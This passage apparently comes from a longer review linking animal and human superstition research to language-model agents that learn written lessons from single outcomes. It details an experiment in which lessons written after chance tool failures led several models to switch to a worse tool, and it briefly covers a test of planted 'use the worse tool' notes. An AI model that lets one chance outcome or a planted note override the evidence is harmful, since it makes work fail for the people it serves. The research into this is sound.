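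How the birds came to peck is even harder to reconcile with Skinner's account. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than doing anything else. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked the wall before.

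The birds also learned when to expect food. The irregular schedule included no interval between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get nothing until at least 21 seconds. Two of the birds pecked less during that gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning. Pecking had no effect on the food, but the birds did more of it when food was more likely.

Staddon and Simmelhag attributed most of the pecking to stimulus substitution. Food makes a pigeon peck, and if food arrives at predictable times, the passage of time comes to trigger pecking too, much as a signal for food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They did not think this explained every case. One of their birds kept its head in the feeder throughout the irregular schedule and began pecking only after they changed the schedule.

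Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, most of them with four birds and food every 15 seconds. In the first, all four birds behaved almost identically. They often circled away after eating, then returned to the feeder wall, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts. None of them pecked it. Four further experiments tested whether accidental reinforcement could account for this behavior:

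| What Timberlake and Lucas changed | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What the four birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn before the free food began | Pecking and turning persist, because food keeps following them | Both habits declined rapidly, and the usual wall behavior replaced them |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then brought it back | New accidents produce new habits | The same wall behavior returned |
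| Delivered food when a bird had stayed by the feeder for 3 seconds | Birds spend much more time by the feeder | Time by the feeder did not rise consistently |
| Withheld food when a bird was near the feeder | Wall behavior does not take hold | All four developed it; one kept it up, and it declined in the other three |

The second row contradicts Skinner's observation of the hopping bird, which was a single case. The last row is the most striking because these birds took up a habit that made them lose food.

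Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding triggers behavior pigeons already use to find food. In their final experiment, they moved the feeder from the wall to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then walked around the center with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for seed. Moving on after a mouthful helps a bird whose food is scattered in patches, but achieves nothing in a cage with one feeder. Bumping against the wall was harder to interpret, but it resembled how young pigeons beg for food.

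Timberlake and Lucas also had trouble reproducing the pecking. Over 50 sessions, only two of four birds began to peck the wall, and both spent more time on the other wall behavior. The researchers therefore rejected stimulus substitution as the general explanation. They still agreed with Staddon and Simmelhag on the main point, that the food schedule brings out behavior the species already has.

### What remains of Skinner's explanation

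Skinner stood by his account, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated the observation many times, often in front of an audience. In the passage, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation has reproduced, he wrote that a hungry pigeon fed every twenty seconds would soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography" (topography means the form of a movement). Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, also questioned whether the later experiments replicated Skinner's, because they concentrated on behavior that had settled down.

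That objection has some merit, because Skinner probably watched his birds for far fewer sessions than Timberlake and Lucas did, and they acknowledge that behavior may vary more at the start. But they had no strong evidence that this variety lasts, and in their first experiment the common pattern appeared within two sessions.

Experiments that remove a real connection between behavior and reward also count against Skinner's account. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews several studies in which pigeons first learned to peck a key for food and then received food whether or not they pecked. Skinner's account predicts that pecking should continue, because food still often follows a peck. In many of the studies, pecking fell, often nearly to zero. The birds' behavior depended on whether food was more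 likely after a peck than at other times, a relation called contingency, and food arriving soon after a peck was not enough to maintain the habit.

In something like the same test with people, therapists sometimes try to reduce self-injury or other problem behavior by giving patients attention, food or breaks on a timer. If accidental reinforcement were powerful, this would often strengthen the behavior they want to stop. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a set of 27 cases in which the treatment generally worked for behavior maintained by other people's responses, and a meta-analysis that found a large average reduction. A few studies have found accidental reinforcement, but it seems to be rare and short-lived.

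Consequences still affect this behavior. Withholding food reduced wall behavior in three of Timberlake and Lucas's birds, and the birds that had learned to turn kept moving about more than the others. Skinner's observation that animals keep up useless behavior while rewards arrive regardless of what they do still stands, but his explanation of how they come to choose that behavior has held up badly.

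### Rewards that people cannot control

Most people in Skinner's situation don't become superstitious. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 undergraduates one at a time in a booth with three levers and did not ask them to do anything specific. A counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed intervals for some students and varying intervals for others. A red lamp and a short buzz accompanied each point, and colored signals unrelated to the points also came on. Three students developed persistent habits. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, another touched many things in the booth, and the third responded in a biased way that Ono called sensory superstition. Most of the others showed no consistent superstition.

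People more easily credit a useless action when they are also doing something that works. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward at irregular times, on average every 30 seconds, and pressing the other never did. Many people kept pressing the useless button because they often pressed it shortly before a press on the working button earned a reward. Catania and Cutts then added a delay so that a press on the working button could not earn a reward soon after a press on the useless one, and useless presses became rarer or stopped. Crediting the useless button is the same error that an eligibility trace produces when it assigns credit to whatever happened recently. Ingvarsson and Fernandez are not convinced that reward caused the extra presses, and suggest that the change in procedure may have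 affected behavior.

In another experiment they describe, Aeschleman and colleagues asked some people to keep the word "good" on a screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing, while a computer showed the words on a schedule that didn't depend on what anyone did. The people most confident that they had found a method were those trying to prevent "bad" when it appeared only once every six minutes, or never. A precaution against something rare nearly always seems to work. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that the experiment measured what people said about their control, and that people may have made up rules for themselves instead of being conditioned. This objection weakens the case for Skinner's mechanism, but it makes the experiment a closer match for language-model agents, whose lessons are also rules in words.

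Helena Matute's *Illusion of Control* (1996) shows that people trying to bring about an outcome can miss the evidence that they don't control it. Participants heard unpleasant noises that they could not control. Those whose task was to stop the noises responded at nearly every opportunity, so they rarely saw what happened when they didn't respond, and they came away believing that they had some control. Others had to find out how much control they had, which meant holding back on some trials, and they judged their lack of control much more accurately.

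The standard measure of contingency shows why holding back matters. It compares how often the outcome follows the action with how often it occurs without it:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose a noise stops early on 75% of trials, whatever anyone does, so the true $\Delta P$ is zero. A person who presses a button on 36 of 40 trials will see the noise stop early after about 27 of the presses, which looks like good control. Only four trials remain to estimate how often the noise stops early without a press. There is a 26% chance that it does so on two or fewer of them, which would make the button seem to help by about 25 percentage points or more. If the person presses on only half the trials, 20 are left for comparison, and the chance that the noise stops early on half of them or fewer is about 1%. Someone who presses every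 time has no trials left for comparison, and neither does an agent that reads the same lesson before every task.

Some people are also more prone to the illusion than others. An experiment on 160 students by Oren Griffiths and colleagues linked superstition to a distorted sense of control, as described in PsyPost's *An altered perception of illusory control helps explain why some people are more superstitious than others* (2018). Griffiths regards such illusions as an exception, since people are normally sensitive to what causes what.

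### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A person can know exactly what caused an outcome and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied this in five experiments with undergraduates, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). The students read about medical decisions or gambles that someone else had made and how each one turned out, then judged the quality of the decision maker's thinking or the decision maker's competence.

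Students rated a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop work. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision higher in versions of the story where the patient lived than in versions where he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both. If a hundred doctors made this decision, a reviewer who judged by results would criticize about eight of them and approve of the rest.

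An outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a surgeon loses far more patients than her colleagues do, she may be missing something that her notes don't show. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by making sure the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. When asked, the students also said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. Yet with gambles, they rated the thinking higher when the option the person had turned down would have ended badly.

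Outcome bias and superstition are different mistakes. A reviewer who blames the doctor's operation for the death is right about the cause but wrong to conclude that the doctor should have decided otherwise. An agent makes the same mistake when it writes a lesson against using its best tool after a chance failure.

### When a false association is worth its cost

These errors look less foolish when we consider the consequences of being wrong. Peter Killeen's *Superstition* (1978) tested whether pigeons can distinguish events they cause from events that merely happen. A bird pecked at a lit key, and sometimes the light changed, either because of the peck or because a computer had changed it independently. The bird then reported the cause by choosing between two other keys, and earned food for correct answers.

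According to Inside Science, the pigeons scored as well as people who attempted the same judgments. Killeen also varied the rewards for the two kinds of correct answer. The birds shifted toward the better-rewarded answer, while their ability to tell the two cases apart stayed about the same. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, distinguishes detectability, which is how well an observer can tell the cases apart, from bias, which is how readily the observer gives one answer over the other. Killeen argued that superstition can come from bias even when detectability is good.

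Suppose the evidence gives a bird a 30% chance that its peck changed the light and a 70% chance that the computer did. If either correct answer earns one grain, the bird should answer "the computer did it", which earns 0.7 grains on average, against 0.3 for "I did it". If a correct "I did it" earns four grains instead, that answer earns 1.2 grains on average, and the bird should give it even though it will be wrong 70% of the time. Someone who counted only the errors would think the bird was bad at judging causes.

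Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko turned this into a condition for natural selection in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009). Let $p$ be the probability that one event really signals another, $b$ the benefit of responding when it does, and $c$ the cost of responding at all. Acting on the association pays when

$$p\,b > c$$

Inside Science uses the example of a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. Suppose cats cause 5% of rustles, and the mouse loses 1 unit of energy each time it runs and 100 units each time it fails to run from a cat. Over 100 rustles, a mouse that always runs loses 100 units, and a mouse that never runs loses 500. Running is the better policy even though 95 of the 100 escapes are unnecessary. The two policies lose the same amount when cats cause 1% of rustles, which is the loss from running divided by the loss from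 failing to run from a cat ($c/b$). If cats caused only one rustle in 200, a mouse that always ran would still lose 100 units per 100 rustles, while one that never ran would lose an average of 50.

Foster and Kokko also showed how selection can favor responding to something that never signals danger. Suppose rustling grass and rustling branches are equally common, branches never hide a cat, and the mouse can't distinguish the two sounds. The average chance of a cat is then 2.5%, still above 1%, so the mouse does best to run from both. It would do better still if it could tell the sounds apart.

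The same reasoning supports some doubtful lessons. An agent that reads an email address twice before sending loses only a few seconds, so the habit is worth having even if it rarely prevents a bounced message. The case is much weaker for lessons that make an agent give up something useful. Suppose an export tool works 95% of the time, a substitute works 80% of the time, and the better tool fails once. Switching raises the chance of success on the next run by 80 percentage points if the tool has broken for good, but lowers it by 15 if the failure was chance. Switching is therefore better only if the probability of a lasting fault is above about 16%. An agent might reasonably use the substitute once while the cause is unclear. If it makes the switch permanent and the failure was chance, a weekly job will fail about eight more times a year.

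The argument also assumes that the consequences of acting or not acting, and their probabilities, have shaped the behavior. Natural selection does this for mice over many generations, because mice that run too often or too rarely leave fewer young. An agent's memory store has no comparable process unless a developer builds one. Precautions that each seemed minor when the agent wrote them can also add up, since fifty one-minute precautions add fifty minutes to every task.

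### How far the comparison with agents holds

Pigeons and agents can both persist in useless behavior because rewards keep coming. Pigeon experiments after Skinner's suggest that the similarity goes a little further. The birds fell back on behavior that usually finds food, rather than repeating whatever they happened to be doing, which is what Skinner thought his birds did. A language model that explains a success similarly falls back on familiar explanations. This is only a resemblance, since the pigeon experiments are not evidence of how a language model produces its explanation.

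The comparison is weakest on how errors fade. Skinner's bird hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped before it gave up. Pigeons that had learned to peck a key often stopped pecking even while free food kept coming. A written lesson doesn't weaken when following it brings no success. It stays until someone edits it or a rule such as ExpeL's vote count removes it. An agent that usually succeeds may never have the run of failures that would prompt it to review the lesson. If the lesson is to avoid a tool, the agent stops collecting the evidence that could show the tool works.

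In other ways agents are closer to the people in these experiments. Aeschleman's participants, unlike a pigeon turning in circles, could say what they thought was keeping "bad" off the screen, and an agent's lesson also often gives a reason. A reason can make a false lesson more persuasive to the next reader, but it also gives that reader something to check. If "the mail server rejects spreadsheets" is true, a spreadsheet sent to a correct address will bounce, so one test message can refute it.

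Written lessons also spread more easily than habits. Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, found that superstitious behavior faded in people who worked alone, while social exposure kept it going. An agent can pick up a written lesson without watching another agent work. A developer can copy the file into a thousand agents, none of which had the experience behind it. If the lesson arrives without a record of that experience, a later agent may have no way of knowing that it rests on one lucky success.

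A developer can, however, test a lesson far more cleanly than a psychologist can test a habit. The developer can delete the lesson from the agent's memory, leave the model's weights and the rest of the memory unchanged, and run the same tasks with and without it. Timberlake and Lucas had no equivalent test, because they could not make a bird forget its training and start again. The runs without the lesson supply the missing half of $\Delta P$, which is how often the agent succeeds without it. If the environment is unpredictable, both versions need enough runs to average out luck, but the developer can still find out that a rule doesn't help without waiting for it to fail thousands of times.

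## Experiments in which luck was assigned

An ordinary log rarely shows whether an outcome was luck. An experimenter can avoid this doubt by fixing the decision and then assigning the outcome, so that the same sound choice succeeds in one version of a task and fails in another. Baron and Hershey did this with people, using stories about operations and gambles. Nakayashiki did the same with language models in *Lessons from Luck* (October 2026). In that experiment, a model also wrote a lesson from the assigned outcome, and a fresh session of the same model read it before choosing what to do next.

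### One choice with two assigned outcomes

Nakayashiki generated 256 small worlds. Each has a routine task, such as exporting data, sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and two tools that do the same job at the same cost but differ in how often they succeed. A log gives each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse tool 50% to 70%. The tools have invented names, so a model has little besides the log to judge them by.

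Each world comes with scripts for a previous run. In each script, an agent reads the log, picks a tool, calls it and reports the result. It picks either the better tool, giving reliability as its reason, or the worse tool, giving no reason. The call then either succeeds or returns a temporary error, such as an unavailable server, and the run ends without a retry. An error from the better tool is a chance failure, and a success with the worse tool is a lucky success.

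A model wrote a lesson from each script using ReasoningBank's released instructions, one set for successes and one for failures. Nakayashiki made two small changes to them, one of which let the model name the tools. A new session of the same model, called the reader, then played an operations agent about to start the next scheduled run. The reader saw the task, both tools, the whole log, the result of the previous run and one memory note. It had to name the tool it would call first, and the experiment ended without running that tool.

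This setup makes it easy to resist a bad lesson, because the reader can check the lesson against the log. The lesson also contains no observation about the tools that the reader lacks. A reader that knew where the lesson came from would have no reason to let it change the choice. (The reader knew only that its notes came from earlier runs of the task, so it could have taken the lesson for wider experience.)

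Eleven models together wrote 33,789 lessons and gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the design and planned analysis before the main run, which rules out picking the most striking comparison afterwards.

### How much one more failure should matter

A sample log in the paper covers two tools for exporting sales records. One succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. Suppose that, before seeing the log, every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. This assumption is called a uniform prior, and with it the estimated success rate after $s$ successes in $n$ runs is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. For the better tool, the estimates before and after one more failure are

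$$\frac{202+1}{240+2} \approx 0.839, \qquad \frac{202+1}{241+2} \approx 0.835$$

The estimate for the worse tool is 0.603, and one more success would raise it only to 0.605. If failures are independent, the better tool would have to fail 95 times in a row before its estimate dropped below the worse tool's. Nakayashiki accepted a world only if the better tool's estimate would still be at least 10 percentage points higher after the better tool failed once more and the worse tool succeeded once more.

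Choosing the worse tool after a failure is a clear error only in the half of the worlds where the log includes a statement that there have been no outages and that failures are independent one-off events. In the other half, the log contains only totals, which don't show the order of the failures. If the better tool's 38 failures in the sample log all came in pairs, its next run after a failure would have only a 50% chance of working, and the worse tool, at 60%, would be the better choice for that run. Nakayashiki therefore treats choosing the worse tool after a failure in these worlds as a departure from what the log favors.

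### Separating the lesson from the news of a failure

A reader might abandon the better tool simply because it has just failed, even without a lesson. To measure this, Nakayashiki gave some readers a true note about the same kind of work that was irrelevant to the choice, and gave other readers the lesson from the previous run. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a run that had used the better one.

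| Result of the previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Difference made by the failure | 11.5 points | 0.3 points |

The right-hand column shows that news of a failure had almost no effect by itself, only 0.3 points. Subtracting this from the 11.5 points in the other column gives a difference in differences of 11.2 points, which the paper reports as +0.112, with a 95% interval from +0.097 to +0.126. Within each row, the readers had the same log and the same report of the previous run, so only the note can explain why they chose differently.

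Two further conditions show that the harm came from the failure lesson together with a reported failure. Some readers saw that the better tool had failed but got a lesson that the model had written from the version in which the tool succeeded. They chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, so simply having a lesson did not cause the harm. Others got the lesson from the failure but saw a report that the better tool had just succeeded, and only 0.2% of them chose the worse tool. If the same is true of lessons kept in a memory store, a bad lesson might do nothing while the tool works and then take effect after each new failure. The experiment did not test this.

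The same calculation for lucky successes gave +0.002, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.005. After the worse tool had succeeded by luck, readers chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant note. The effect is far below 0.10, the threshold Nakayashiki had set in advance for a sizable effect. But every reader could also see the worse tool's poor record in the log. An agent with only the lesson has much less reason to doubt a success, and a lucky method did spread from task to task in at least one web agent's memory.

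### Where the effect was large

The effect of a chance failure was +0.042 in worlds whose log stated that failures are independent and +0.181 in worlds whose log did not. Most of the average therefore comes from cases in which a reader could reasonably have wondered whether the tool was still down. That doubt can't fully explain the effect, because readers with the irrelevant note had the same incomplete logs and almost never switched. The lesson seems to have made readers act on a doubt they might otherwise have ignored. Only the smaller figure measures plain mistakes, and Nakayashiki presents the split as descriptive because it compares different worlds.

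The effect also varied widely between models. It was zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which never chose the worse tool in the situations used to calculate it. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest effect, at +0.352. After a chance failure, it chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs when it had the lesson. Six of the eleven models met the paper's full test for luck influencing the next decision. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had small positive effects but did not meet the test. Each model read only its own lessons, so these figures can't show whether a model with a large effect wrote worse lessons or followed them less critically.

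The error modestly raises the chance of failure in a single run. With the two tools in the sample log, choosing the worse one lowers the chance of success by about 23 percentage points. If an agent chose wrongly in an extra 11.2% of runs that follow a chance failure, between two and three more of every hundred such runs would fail. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figure would be about eight.

In one backup task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote the sensible lesson that if a backup tool returns an error and the task still allows another action, the agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. The reader then applied this lesson to a new run, in which nothing had gone wrong yet, and started with the worse tool because the better one had "just failed". According to the task's log, failures were independent. When given the irrelevant note instead of this lesson, the reader chose the better tool and cited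 both its record (309 successes in 365 runs, against 196 for the other tool) and the independence of failures.

Grok 4.7 went further after a job scheduler evicted one of its builds. It wrote that an agent should not pick a tool from long-run averages alone, because a historical success rate is "a weak tie-break, not a health check". This is much closer to a superstitious lesson as defined earlier, because it uses one chance failure to argue in general against using the best evidence available. Claude Opus 5.5 drew the opposite lesson from a failed shipping request. It gave both tools' success rates, noted that about one run in eight should fail anyway, and advised keeping the better tool.

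These examples suggest two ways luck can affect the next decision. A writer can draw a false conclusion from the failure, or it can write sound advice about recovering from an error that a reader then applies at the wrong moment. Nakayashiki did not measure how often each happened, so some of the 11.6% may come from good lessons used badly. A later system's writing prompt, printed in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), might help with both problems. It requires conditional advice after failures, forbids claiming that one episode proves future effectiveness, and requires each lesson to be labelled with the phase of work it applies to, such as tool selection or error recovery. An "error recovery" label on the backup lesson would have shown the reader more clearly that it did not apply to the first call of a new run.

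Searching lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have found the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures and was never misled, while Grok 4.7 never named it and had an effect of +0.105.

A model that resists a planted instruction may still follow a bad lesson. Nakayashiki gave some readers a note that told them to use the worse tool on every run, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never complied in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 complied in only four, yet both were among the six models whose own lessons carried the effect of luck into later choices. Unlike the planted note, a lesson comes with a reason, but the experiment can't show that this made the difference. A developer who tested these two models only with planted instructions would have concluded that their memory was safe.

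### Does the failure instruction presuppose a fault?

The model received different instructions for failures and successes, which may help explain why only failures had a sizable effect. For failures, it was asked for ways to prevent a repeat and told that it must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed". A model that follows these instructions has to find something to prevent, even when the agent made the best available choice and the server was down for a minute, and with only two tools, the most obvious change is to use the other one.

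Nakayashiki offers this explanation but did not test it, and there are others. Only the script for a good choice includes a reason (the tool is more reliable), so a writer looking at a lucky success has no stated reasoning to praise. The writer can also see in the log that the tool's record is poor. In addition, an error message gives the writer something definite to build a rule on, which a plain success message does not. Mistral Large 4, for example, wrote that a lock timeout, which happens when a database is too busy, is a signal to switch tools at once.

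The best evidence for the explanation comes from two changes to the instructions that Nakayashiki tried on the same scripts. One kept ReasoningBank's separate instructions and added a three-sentence note. The note told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat a single outcome by itself as evidence about the decision, and to recommend something different only if the decision had been unsound. With this note, readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure 7.5% of the time instead of 11.6%.

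The other change replaced the pair with a single instruction for both outcomes, and told the writer to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. This brought the rate down to 3.1%, still well above the 0.4% with an irrelevant note. It alters two things at once, since it removes the demand to explain a failure and also gives permission to recommend nothing. Testing each part separately would show which of them helped. The results by model are uneven:

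| Model | Original instructions | With the three-sentence note | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
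| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The figures are the share of runs after a chance failure in which the reader chose the worse tool. The single instruction nearly removed the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, which fits the idea that the original wording pushed them to find a fault. Mistral Large 4 hardly changed under either version. It wrote its lesson about lock timeouts even with the three-sentence note in its prompt, so a model may not heed such a warning. The note worked better than the single instruction for Grok 4.7 but much worse for Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer would have to test the wording on the model that will use it.

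### What a single lesson in a synthetic world leaves open

The experiment tests one step of a longer process, in which a reader sees a single lesson once. A real memory store may hold hundreds of lessons, and a search selects which ones the agent sees. The experiment did not test whether lessons from separate chance failures could reinforce one another, or whether lessons from successes could outweigh them. The worlds are also artificial, so the 11.6% is not an estimate of how often working agents make this mistake. That rate would depend on how often they choose between interchangeable tools, how often good tools fail by chance and how often the search returns the relevant lesson when it would mislead the agent.

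A reader without the log might be much more vulnerable, because it would have nothing to check the lesson against. Many agents in practice keep lessons but no table of success rates. Nakayashiki did not include such a reader in the main experiment. Readers in a pilot version had only memory to rely on, but an audit found that they were responding to the order in which the tools appeared, not to the lesson's recommendation.

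It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the advice. A reader given a failure lesson learns about the failure twice, once from the report of the previous run and again from the lesson, and the repetition alone may make the failure seem more important. As a control, Nakayashiki recommends a note that records the same failure as a plain fact, with no interpretation or advice. If readers given that note chose the worse tool as often as readers given the lesson, the effect would come from repeating the failure rather than from drawing a lesson from it.

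### Wins, losses and recent outcomes in repeated choice

Perhaps language models react more strongly to failures than to successes, with or without a written lesson. In a separate group of experiments relevant to this possibility, a model chooses between the same two options many times and sees the payoff after each choice. Psychologists describe this behavior using the win-stay rate, which is how often a player repeats a choice after a win, and the lose-shift rate, which is how often a player changes it after a loss. If models were generally oversensitive to failure, their lose-shift rate would be high.

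An early experiment found the opposite. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 play pairs of slot machines. They described its choices with a simple learning model in which each result moves the estimated value $V$ of a machine part of the way toward the reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.87 when the result was better than expected and only 0.10 when it was worse. If the estimate for a machine stood at 50%, a win would raise it to about 94%, while a loss would lower it only to 45%. People in a similar experiment showed the same imbalance, though less strongly. When the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid, worse-than-expected results changed the estimate for that machine more than better-than-expected ones did, so both patterns favored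 the choice already made.

The imbalance disappeared when the prompt presented the plays as someone else's. This could matter for lessons, because ReasoningBank's failure instruction introduces the log as an account of how "an agent" tried and failed, so a writer may not treat the choice as its own. This is a conjecture, since Nakayashiki did not vary whose choice it was.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended instead to follow the latest result. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point nine times out of ten and lost 10 points otherwise. Option B loses a tenth of a point per choice on average, yet the models picked it 74% to 90% of the time. They mostly avoided it right after a 10-point loss, but this reaction had nearly vanished one trial later.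 Across four tasks, 78% to 91% of the models' choices were the option that had done better in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices. The habit persisted even when every prompt included the complete history.

Following the latest result doesn't predict the difference that Nakayashiki found, because it would make a model return to a bad tool after a lucky success as well as leave a good tool after a chance failure. It also fits badly with the behavior of the readers who got an irrelevant note. They too had just seen the better tool fail, but they stayed with it 99.6% of the time.

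The discrepancy may arise partly because Nakayashiki's experiment used newer models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models single choices between risky options, with either the exact odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of leading reasoning models, which are trained to solve mathematical problems, closely followed the higher average payoff, and switching from odds to past payoffs usually changed those choices only moderately. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse when they had to work from past payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky tested two small conversational models of an earlier generation, so their finding should not be generalized to all current agents. The tasks also differ, because a model given "202 of 240" in a log does not have to count the outcomes itself.

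Two papers from 2026 point most clearly to the opposite imbalance. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets a hundred times in search of gold. In one condition, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, so the choice made no difference. People divided their visits about evenly. At their least random settings, the models made at least 80 of their 100 visits to the same planet in 90% to 97% of runs. They almost always started with the planet named first, and an early win there helped to fix the habit. After a loss, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

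This looks much more like a lucky success that sticks. It did the models no harm because the planets were equally good, but an agent that settled on a tool this way would seldom find out whether another was better. In Nakayashiki's worlds, the log already showed a better alternative to the option that had succeeded by luck. That may explain the near-zero effect there better than any general immunity to lucky successes.

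Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) changed the odds during play in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. Models chose between two planets. At the start, one gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. The odds later became even or reversed without notice, although the prompt had warned that such changes might happen. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 200 games of 250 rounds under each of two schedules of changes. All three repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, DeepSeek-V3.2 switched about 4% of the time and the other two models 21% to 24%, compared with 49.5% for people.

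A low lose-shift rate can be reasonable. Suppose a player is 90% sure that planet E is the one paying off 80% of the time, and the only alternative is that the odds are reversed. One loss lowers that confidence to 69%, so the player should stay. A second loss in a row lowers it to 36%, so the player should switch. The models were right to stay after a single loss, but they were far too slow to switch after several. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 kept choosing the old favorite for an average of 7 to 11 rounds after a change in the odds, compared with about three for people, and DeepSeek-V3.2 took much longer.

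These results do not predict the asymmetry in *Lessons from Luck*. They suggest that a model left to itself tends to stay with its choice after a failure, as the readers with an irrelevant note did. The comparison is loose, because the models in the planet games had to answer with a single letter and had no written lesson. But it makes a general oversensitivity to loss an unlikely explanation. The asymmetry may instead come from having to write about the loss, because staying with a choice is harder to defend when the prompt asks for strategies to prevent the failure in future than when it asks only for the next choice.

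### Failures that do signal a change

Nakayashiki assigned only temporary failures. A changed instruction that teaches an agent to ignore such failures might also teach it to ignore signs that a tool is permanently broken, and nobody has yet tested the two changed instructions on that case.

Models can adjust after a single failure when the task makes clear what the failure means. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task with a hidden rule that switches without warning. In sessions where the models could infer the structure of the task, their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a switch, then rose to about 80% on the next trial, compared with over 90% for people. In sessions that did not allow this inference, both models and people adjusted gradually.

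Tool failures are seldom so easy to interpret. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, of which only one was reliable at a time. The reliable group could change during a 90-turn session, but the tools' descriptions stayed the same. GPT-5.5 coped by calling several groups at once, which wasted calls but usually reached a group that worked. It completed at least 69% of turns after the last possible change. Other models often settled into a routine that left out the reliable group. In the worst case, when the reliable group was one that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 23% of turns.

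Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The score is the chance that tool calls picked at random, one from each stretch after a possible change, all went to the reliable group. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models barely improved.

The same instruction would do harm in a world like the one in Nakayashiki's sample log. An agent that switched after every failure would use the better tool on only 71% of runs in the long term and succeed on 77% of all runs, against 84% if it stayed with the better tool. Whether "switch after a failure" is a good lesson or a superstitious one depends on how often tools break for good. An agent can't tell that from a single failure, but it usually can after a few more runs. A tool that has broken for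 good will fail three times in a row, while the better tool in the sample log would do so by chance in only 0.4% of sets of three runs. An agent that waited for the third failure in a row would lose two extra runs when the tool was broken, but it would rarely abandon a tool that still worked.

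## Experiments with failures that never happened and rules wider than their evidence

The failures in Nakayashiki's experiment all happened, even if they meant little. But a model can also fix a failure that never happened, or learn a procedure that is right for one task and use it on another where it is wrong. Three groups of researchers studied these errors in 2026, using tasks in which the model saw correct evidence and nothing went wrong by chance.

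### A guard against a move nobody made

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the software around an agent instead of its memory store. Developers often add small checks, called guards, that repair an agent's garbled commands or block forbidden ones. Some now let a language model read the agent's logs and choose the guards. Like a lesson, a guard chosen this way comes from past episodes and affects later ones, but it works through code rather than advice.

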